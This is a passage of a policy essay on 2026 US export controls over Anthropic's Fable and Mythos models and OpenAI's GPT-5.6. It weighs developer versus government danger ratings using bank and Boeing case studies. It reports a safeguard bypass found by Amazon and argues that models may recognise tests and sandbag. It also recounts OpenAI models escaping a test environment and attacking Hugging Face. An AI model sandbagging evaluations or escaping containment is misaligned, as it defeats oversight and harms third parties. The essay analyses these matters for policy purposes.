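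Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. Moussouris, who had helped with an international agreement on controlling exports of dual-use technology, also called the restriction "heavy handed", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

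The letter only partly supported Anthropic. It described models of the Mythos class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic, however, says Mythos 5 does this better than any other model. If the letter is right, the government had little reason to single out Fable, but Anthropic also had less reason to keep Mythos from the public. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the controls, criticized some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat.

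### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce can require a licence only for exports and similar transfers. Its rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. A model's weights fit this rule well, but Fable's customers sent questions over the internet and got answers back, without ever receiving the weights.

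Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as a release. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release of the technology behind it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could answer that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

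The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreign nationals of every country. The essay concludes that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain".

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds Commerce's authority more plausible. The rules define technology so broadly that an answer from Fable might count if it helped someone develop a controlled hacking tool. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop them, which is also the technical point in dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because the controls had not traditionally covered it.

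A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to settle the question.

### What the public record shows about Fable

It is hard to say whether the government over-designated Fable, because it had published no criterion, and the classified test the executive order called for wasn't due until August. The nearest thing to a criterion was an administration official's statement to Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government.

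By that standard, Fable was obviously covered, since it was the same model. But then Amazon's discovery would have been irrelevant, and officials should have objected when Anthropic told them about the launch. If the standard was instead how much help users could get from Fable, the discovery was relevant, and the decision depended on how much more help it made available. The administration seems to have used both standards. Anthropic consistently used the second, which suited its commercial interests.

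The public evidence on how much the bypass unlocked favours Anthropic. The company named the models it said could do the same things, so anyone with Amazon's report could check its claim, and the government has not published a rebuttal. But the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which ran the comparison and gave Moussouris the report. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but according to Nolan, the basis for this suspicion was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company. Proof of such use would make the government's urgency much easier to understand.

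Amazon got past the safeguards within about two days of launch, which is another reason for concern that Anthropic's comparison doesn't address. The result was harmless, by Anthropic's account, but officials could reasonably have worried that somebody would soon find a more serious bypass, which Anthropic itself had said probably existed.

Even if officials were right to worry, a rule based on nationality was badly suited to the danger. Lutnick's letter left American criminals free to use Fable, while cutting off British hospitals and some of the engineers who would have to fix the problem. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, which kept American criminals from using them but also cut off all the legitimate American users.

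The end of the controls doesn't settle who was right, because both sides can claim it as a success. The government got a better filter and a promise of earlier access to future models, while Anthropic got its product back after showing, in its view, that the bypass was minor. Now that Anthropic has blocked Amazon's technique, an independent laboratory could test it on the original Fable and on rival models, and publish the results without the method. This would show how much extra help the bypass gave, but not any secret intelligence about who was using it.

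Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks to make future disputes of this kind easier to resolve. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies, so developers would again write the criterion.

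### GPT-5.6 and a request before launch

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone in late June. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

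OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview with about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had "shared" their participation with the government. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

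OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the models, below the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack without help. It was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. The model could therefore be below OpenAI's highest threshold and still be at or near the level that worried the government, without either having misjudged it.

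OpenAI said it was releasing GPT-5.6 in phases partly because thresholds can't capture every way that people might use a model. Altman, however, called the limited preview "bad news" and attributed it to the government's request.

### A framework that few people have read

A White House official said the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline in early August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The administration went through the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers who weren't invited could not find out the thresholds or who the trusted partners would be.

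People who attended or heard about the meetings have described parts of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed (its developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, rather than a single agency.

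The exemption for open models is odd if the purpose is to reduce danger. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add a filter, as Anthropic did, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A check before release is therefore more valuable for an open model. The exemption adds little risk while open models are clearly weaker, but if they are only months behind, one of them could soon match the model that prompted the June controls. The government might also doubt that it can do much about Chinese developers, who have no reason to volunteer.

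The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting they were considering extending the framework to open models. Mitchell also reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open models, had met Trump and two cabinet members the week before. The timing alone doesn't show that Huang influenced the exemption.

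Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This gives reviewers something like the finished product, but by then the developer may have used the model for months. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and carried out thousands of hacking actions against Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A review shortly before release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

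Mitchell's sources defended the secrecy by citing national security and the fact that the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson, the head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the test, but not to hide how the programme works. A published test could help adversaries, but it's harder to see how they would benefit from knowing who reviews a model, how long the review takes or what a company can do if it disagrees. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies alike.

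CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

### Whether the voluntary system is really a licence

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government now effectively licenses powerful models. The think tank, which opposes the administration on many issues, acknowledges that no single step created this system. But the government had forced one company's models off the market, and two weeks later a rival accepted limits on its launch and then waited for approval. Someone familiar with the Fable case drew the same lesson, telling Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." The R Street Institute, another think tank, asked whether the government now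 had a "kill-switch" that it could use whenever someone reported a flaw.

The administration can point out that its order disclaims any licensing requirement and that OpenAI agreed to a request with no legal force. Sacks and other officials also presented the Anthropic controls as a last resort after hours of persuasion. On this view, the government used an existing power in an emergency and stopped using it once Anthropic fixed the problem.

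Kessler's testimony weakens this defence. When asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that ignores the framework therefore risks an export order, and the Fable case showed how quickly one can be issued. Developers of models at Mythos's level don't legally need permission to release them, but doing so without it carries considerable risk.

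This arrangement lacks some protections that a formal licensing system usually has. A company that applies for an ordinary export licence knows which rule it must satisfy, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on releasing frontier models, but said more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

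### The Pentagon's label and the question of motive

The Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. It distrusts this administration mainly because of a dispute that began before Fable existed.

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over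 Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through the court's opinion.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

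| | Pentagon's label | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government used | Procurement law | An export licence requirement | A request |
| Its stated concern | Relying on Claude in military systems | Foreigners getting past the safeguards | Security, while testing rules were unfinished |
| The company's response | Sued | Complied under protest | Agreed, but objected to it as a lasting practice |
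| Outcome | One designation struck down, one upheld | Lifted after 18 days | Broad launch cleared after 12 days |

The label concerns whether the Pentagon can depend on a supplier, not how dangerous Claude's abilities are, but it suggests that officials might have wanted to punish Anthropic. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the June export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks some models may need export restrictions, said the administration had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic" and questioned whether security was the real reason for the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

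The appeals court's ruling makes it harder to argue that the label was baseless, because the majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk of the kind the law covers. But officials can have adequate legal grounds for a decision and also want to hurt the company. The ruling also concerned the label, not the export order.

GPT-5.6 is better evidence against a purely political motive, because the government also restricted this model from Anthropic's main rival when it approached Mythos's abilities. Officials sent OpenAI a request rather than an order, but they had also started with a request to Anthropic, which refused to withdraw Fable. Nobody knows whether they would have sent OpenAI a similar order if it had refused too.

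## Which side is likelier to misjudge: the arguments from interest and from knowledge

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much Fable could help an attacker, and outsiders had little evidence to judge who was right. In such disputes, people often fall back on general reasons for trusting one side. Developers have an interest in a low danger rating, but they also know their models best.

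| | Argument from interest | Argument from knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Developers gain when their models get a low rating | Rating a model takes close knowledge of it |
| Second premise | Gain biases judgement | Developers have more of this knowledge than outsiders |
| Third premise | Outsiders lack this bias | Outsiders can't catch up in time |
| Conclusion | Outsiders should designate | Developers should designate |

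A developer can know its model well and still underrate the danger, so the factual premises of both arguments could be true. Interest biases a developer's ratings downward, while a lack of knowledge leads to errors in both directions.

In an invented example, a model counts as dangerous if it scores at least 100 on a danger scale. The developer's estimates average 10 points too low, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An agency's estimates are right on average but vary more, with a standard deviation of 15. If both follow a bell curve, the chances of a wrong designation are as follows.

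| Model's true score | Developer gets it wrong | Agency gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (dangerous) | 2% | 9% |
| 110 (dangerous) | 50% | 25% |
| 90 (not dangerous) | Almost never | 25% |

The developer is better than the agency at recognizing very dangerous models and harmless ones, but it misses half of the models moderately over the threshold. Which of them judges better overall depends on how biased the developer is, how much the agency doesn't know, and how many models are near the threshold. Nobody has measured these things for AI, but economists have measured the bias of banks.

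### German banks that rated their own loans

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under rules that took effect in 2007, large banks could use their own models, once supervisors had approved them, to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, so banks gained from rating their loans as safe.

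Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that chose this system, using loans from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models gradually, one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not yet for others. Many firms also borrowed from two banks at once, and one bank's estimate might count towards its capital while the other's did not.

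Banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when those estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. The gap remained after the economists allowed for differences between banks.

| | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over five years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
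| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of the estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

Behn and colleagues found that banks did not significantly lower their default estimates for existing loans when those loans moved to the new system. But underestimation was worse among loans made after the reform. In 2009, estimates for loans from the first year of the new rules fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans from the year before. The bias was also stronger at banks short of capital and where the rules gave banks more discretion. The models seem to have become less reliable once money depended on them. This could happen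 without anyone deciding to lie, and the researchers don't accuse the banks of fraud.

The study also supports part of the argument from knowledge. The models that determined capital were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. Like the developer in the invented example, the banks had good information about which loans were riskier but underestimated the overall risk. Supervisors examined and approved these models, but the estimates were still too low in all five years.

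### American banks rating the same borrowers

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large banks that had shared in the same loans in the United States. Each bank reported its own estimate of the borrower's chance of default, and the economists measured how far each estimate was from the median for that loan. Their data covered 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013.

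One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower ones. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with an estimate about 0.07 percentage points lower. The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital changed, so it didn't arise only because some banks were always more optimistic.

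This method compares banks with their median, so it would not have revealed the error if all 15 had underestimated a borrower's risk. But the bank at 69% above the median could have saved capital by reporting less risk, as the others could. Its high estimates are a counterexample to the crude argument that interest fully determines ratings, though interest does influence them.

The link between low capital and low estimates was weaker for publicly traded borrowers. Plosser and Santos suggest that banks have less discretion when more hard information about a borrower is public.

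### Boeing's rating of the 737 MAX software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf in certifying the company's aircraft. Under this system, Boeing assessed the hazards of MCAS, software on its 737 MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", which carry stricter safety requirements.

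According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, Boeing assumed that if the 737 MAX's MCAS software moved the tail by mistake, pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counteract it. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it, which also shook the pilot's control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on three flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and none of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. One crew landed safely, but the other two flights crashed, killing 346 people.

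Boeing had some evidence that its assumption was wrong. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, reports that Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about the test and didn't.

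The committee also found that Boeing employees had planned in 2013 to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling MCAS new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

Boeing's interest doesn't fully explain its rating, because the criterion was also faulty. Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed FAA guidance, and it used them for all its aircraft. An outside engineer who applied the same guidance might have reached the same rating. But an outsider would have had less reason to ignore the 2012 test, if Boeing had disclosed it.

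The FAA was also poorly placed to correct the rating. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog (OIG, 2021) found that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing knew more and had a reason to play down the danger, so the arguments from knowledge and from interest both fit the case well.

### How far banks and Boeing resemble AI companies

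A bank saves some capital each time it lowers an estimate, but an AI company gains mainly when a lower estimate puts a model under a threshold. Bias in AI ratings is therefore likely to matter most in borderline cases, such as Anthropic's August 2026 estimate that AI had sped up its research by slightly less than a factor of two. A company also gains less from a low rating if designation would only require it to add filters before selling the model than if it would have to withdraw the model.

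AI companies get less feedback than banks. A bank learns within a year whether a borrower has defaulted, and supervisors require it to compare its estimates with the results. The German banks still underestimated defaults. An AI company seldom learns whether a model it cleared could have helped build a weapon, so nothing forces it to correct a rating that was too low.

If the American banks are a guide, however, public information should leave AI companies less room to shade their ratings. Journalists, rivals and researchers read a company's report on its new flagship model, while few people examine a bank's estimate for one borrower. Public scrutiny helps less when the important evidence is private, as it was in Anthropic's assessment of how fast AI was advancing its research.

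Boeing's tests are a closer parallel. Its simulator left out conditions that pilots would face in a real failure, and Anthropic's early tests left out techniques that skilled users would try. Both omissions made a low rating more likely. Boeing was also racing Airbus, as the AI companies are racing each other. But Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA before it could sell the plane, while no American agency formally certifies AI models.

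The bank and Boeing cases make it likely that AI companies tend to give low ratings when a high one would be expensive. We can't tell from these cases how strong that tendency is, and we have no good reason to apply the German figure of 22 to 29% to AI.

### Liability, reputation and dissent

Developers also have reasons to avoid rating a model's danger too low. If the model causes a disaster, they could face lawsuits and lose customers, and their own staff might object. Boeing had all of these reasons and still described MCAS as a minor addition. The crashes and the grounding of its best-selling jet cost it billions of dollars, according to Fortune (2020), far more than anyone could have hoped to save with that description.

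Liability can deter people who know they are taking a risk, but it does less to deter those who have persuaded themselves that the risk is small. It may also be a weaker deterrent for AI. Investigators can usually work out why a plane crashed, while it could be hard to prove that a particular model made an attack possible. And a catastrophe could cause more damage than an AI company could pay for.

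The 737 MAX is famous because the system failed, and hazards that companies rate correctly don't prompt congressional reports, so the case is a poor guide to how often liability works. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General noted that the FAA had historically maintained an excellent safety record. Manufacturers' fear of crashes probably contributed to that record.

In 2015 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the plane with that weakness. In a company survey the next year, 39% of these representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of the four representatives who knew about the 2012 simulator result told the FAA.

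AI researchers can probably change jobs more easily than Boeing's engineers could, which makes it safer for them to speak up. But dissent affects a rating only if it reaches someone willing and able to change the rating. In its survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic questioned only the employees who had given the more worrying answers.

### What government testers know

The argument from knowledge is strongest when a threshold concerns something inside the company. METR could not have estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving without the company's data. But anyone with access to a model can test its hacking ability. Judging the result takes knowledge of weapons, defences and likely attackers, and governments often know more about these than AI companies do. For example, the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis before IBM's engineers discovered it.

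Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "inherent information deficit" between industry and government, which they want developers to reduce by reporting more. They note that aviation regulators can carry out sweeping inspections and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Yet in those fields the FAA misunderstood MCAS and German supervisors approved models that set risk too low, so access is not enough by itself. Kolt and colleagues also say that a government body needs technical competence and independence, among other things, and that building this capacity will take significant time and talent.

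Governments already test many AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Outsiders can therefore examine at least some models before the public gets them.

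They can also find things a company's own process misses. The British institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although Anthropic's paid testers had found none. But that was a test of safeguards, and good jailbreakers are not necessarily good at judging whether a model meets a biological weapons threshold. The totals of 30 systems and 40 evaluations don't show how often the testers disagreed with a developer's rating, or who was right when they did.

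CAISI's funding looks modest but not hopeless. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. If each tester cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, the full amount would pay for 25 people. METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, so 25 people could do roughly 40 such studies a year. The number could be much lower, because AI companies compete for the same experts and some tests need expensive laboratory work. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers CAISI underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

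Limited access and unstable leadership may be bigger problems. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers, and much of its work depends on the developers' cooperation. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies the security of machine learning, told Goldman that 23 of the security risks his group had identified were inside the models, where only the companies could manage them. In the spring of 2026 the government dismissed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, within days of appointing him. Burns had worked on Anthropic's technical staff, so he had knowledge that outsiders usually lack. Unnamed officials complained that nobody had told them about the appointment.

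Whether outsiders can catch up in time also depends on who sets the deadline. CAISI had less than a day to evaluate Amazon's report about Fable before the Commerce Department restricted the model, but the government chose to act that quickly. Under the June executive order, officials can have a model for up to 30 days. That may be enough to test the model's hacking ability, but METR needed much longer to study Anthropic's pace of research.

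### Models that suspect a test

Even a tester with full access can get a misleading result if the model behaves differently during tests. If a model detects that it may be in a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, though it may behave the same way in both.

Developers have this problem too, because a model might also recognize their tests. A model that recognized a test of dangerous abilities could deliberately do badly on it, which would make the rating unreliable.

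A developer still has some advantages. Its employees may use a model for weeks before release, and records of that work show how the model behaves on real tasks. The developer also knows how it trained the model and can examine what happens inside it. An outsider with the same records and access would share most of these advantages, so this is largely another argument for giving outsiders more information.

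If developers and outside authorities both rely on tests that a model can recognize, they may be fooled in the same way. A second opinion would then catch fewer errors than if the two sides judged independently. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how audits and monitoring could get worse as models take on longer tasks with less supervision.

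### Whether outsiders are unbiased

Outside officials don't usually profit from selling the product, but they have their own interests. Employees who classify state secrets risk more by marking too little than too much. In 2025, the leaders of the National Institutes of Health had reason to prefer a long list of dangerous experiments.

Other officials tend to be too lenient. The Commerce Department put some products under its own looser export rules when they belonged under the State Department's. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee describes FAA managers who overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including in a dispute over protecting the 787 from lightning. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason people didn't report them.

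People also move between government and AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI, later took a job at Anthropic. These moves bring useful knowledge to both sides, but an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend it. Barring them would reduce this conflict of interest but worsen the government's shortage of expertise.

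The Trump administration has conflicting aims for AI. Kevin Hassett, one of the president's economic advisers, told Fox Business in May 2026 that the government wanted American AI to lead the world and be safe. The desire to lead favours low danger ratings, while the desire for safety favours caution. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, worried that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude makes it harder to rule out a political motive in its treatment of Fable.

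The government's test of models' hacking ability also lacks an outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside experts can catch the agency's mistakes. An official with no stake in a company can still defend a bad test because their own agency designed it.

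The argument from interest therefore needs a weaker third premise, that outsiders lack the developer's bias. If that premise holds, a developer is more likely than an agency to underrate the danger of a borderline model when a high rating would seriously hurt the developer's interests. But the agency isn't necessarily more accurate overall, especially if it knows little about the model.

A developer's bias is at least fairly predictable. An agency's bias depends on which mistakes its leaders expect to be blamed for, and that can change quickly. The Trump administration came into office criticizing its predecessor's AI safety work and removed the word "safety" from the name of the institute that tests models. By May 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was considering oversight similar to what it had criticized. The new model was a good reason to reconsider, but an agency's ratings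 could also change after an election, even if the models are no more dangerous than before.

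## What under-designation and over-designation cost

A developer and an official who agree about the evidence can still disagree about whether to designate a model as dangerous, because a mistake has different consequences for each of them. If both think the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, they still have to decide whether 5% is enough to designate it.

### How likely danger has to be

Call the probability that a model is dangerous *p*, the cost of missing a dangerous model *U*, and the cost of needlessly designating a harmless one *V*. Leaving the model undesignated has an expected cost of *pU*, and designating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*V*. Designation is the cheaper choice when *pU* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which rearranges to:

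*p* > *V* / (*U* + *V*)

With *U* at 100 and *V* at 1, the line is 1/101, or about 1%. A developer might bear all of *V* but only 5 of the 100, because most of the harm falls on strangers, so it would draw the line at 1/6, or about 17%. An official blamed for every miss might feel the full 100 but only a tenth of *V*, and would draw the line at about 0.1%.

| Who decides | Line | Model with a 5% chance of being dangerous | Model with a 0.5% chance |
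|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's costs | 1% | Designates | Doesn't designate |
| Developer | 17% | Doesn't designate | Doesn't designate |
| Official | 0.1% | Designates | Designates |

The developer's decision not to designate the 5% model leaves society about 4 worse off, on average, than designating it would have, while the official's decision to designate the 0.5% model causes a loss of only about 0.5. Nobody knows the real mix of models, but if there are a hundred like the second for every five like the first, the official's decisions cause a total loss of about 50 and the developer's about 20.

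All these numbers are illustrative. *U* is lower if few people want to misuse a model or if society has prepared for misuse. *U* also includes only the harm that designation would prevent, so if the safeguards stop half the harm, *U* falls to 50 and the 1% threshold rises to about 2%. *V* is much higher if designation takes a product off the market than if it adds a filter. Stronger liability would raise the developer's figure of 5, and a right of appeal might make the official feel more of *V*.

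The formula also assumes that designating a dangerous model does no harm, but filters on such a model block some legitimate users too. If designation does harm *V* whether or not the model is dangerous, the line becomes *V*/*U*, which raises the developer's line from 17% to 20% and hardly changes the other two.

Neither side can easily estimate *U* alone, because companies know more about their models and governments know more about likely attackers.

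### What a missed danger could cost

The best evidence on releasing a model without safeguards comes from open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, so their developers can't enforce safeguards on them. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They used security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

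It is less clear how much damage such models have done outside tests. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. Lambert thought that GLM-5.3 had by then reached a similar level, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. Lambert expected attacks to accelerate rather than jump suddenly.

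A wave of critical software flaws followed, which people named "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The number of flaws disclosed is a poor measure of harm because it includes flaws that defenders find and fix. So for hacking, *U* looks serious but probably smaller than some people feared in April. Biological weapons have no similar track record, and one success could be far worse, so using the same *U* for both would be a mistake.

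A missed designation can also leave a model's weights poorly guarded, because companies tighten security when a model crosses their capability thresholds. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that thieves have more reason to steal weights as models become more powerful and expensive to develop. But there is little public evidence on how often anyone succeeds, so this harm is mostly conjecture. Its size depends on how long a thief would otherwise have to wait for an equally good open-weight model.

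In at least one documented case of dangerous use inside a company, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials but did not tamper with the public models. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had rated the models too low. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their hacking ability, so a test meant to prevent under-designation caused the accident. But a higher rating beforehand might have led OpenAI to run the test in a more secure environment.

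Authorities may also learn about a danger too late. According to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. Five days is not long, but *The Courtesy Regime*, a commentary on this and similar incidents, argues that no law required the companies involved to disclose anything. If so, another company could have kept quiet.

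When information arrives late, defenders have less time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares open and closed models on hacking tasks and estimates that the best open ones were four to seven months behind. During those months, defenders can use the closed models to fix flaws before attackers get a similarly capable model without safeguards. An authority that finds out two months late loses 29% to 50% of that time.

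### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A company can withdraw a model that it serves over the internet, but it cannot withdraw weights that people have downloaded. Those people can remove the safeguards and run the model on private computers where nobody can monitor them. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

Suppose a company serving a model online would notice misuse early enough to prevent 90% of the harm. *U* then falls from 100 to 10, and the line rises from 1% to about 9%. The company can reasonably accept more risk with this model than with one whose weights it is about to publish.

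A publication decision is also worth delaying if better evidence is coming. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a model is dangerous, which is below the 1% threshold, but a month of tests would settle the question, and a month's delay causes a loss of 0.1. Publishing now has an expected loss of 0.5, so waiting is better. The same is true whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%, which is also the threshold used by the official who fears blame. That threshold is too cautious for a permanent designation, but about right for one that lasts a month.

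However, the pause has to end on time, and the 2025 suspension of American pathogen research did not. At a loss of 0.1 a month, a 14-month pause would result in a loss of 1.4, more than the 1 that the example assumes for a permanent designation. Lifting a needless designation doesn't recover the time already lost.

The harm from some missed dangers can be partly undone. Hugging Face, for example, could replace the stolen credentials but could not retrieve any data the intruder had copied. If someone else would soon have published an equally capable model, even publishing weights may only bring a danger forward. The extra harm is then whatever attackers do in the meantime, plus the time defenders lose to prepare.

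### What a needless designation could cost

The evidence for *V* is uneven.

| Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Safeguards block defenders | At least one documented case |
| Medical research slows down | Conjecture |
| Users move to less guarded models | People have measured the move, but not how much designation contributed |
| Safety research slows down | Conjecture |
| People stop believing warnings | Conjecture |
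| Developers avoid tests | An argument from incentives |

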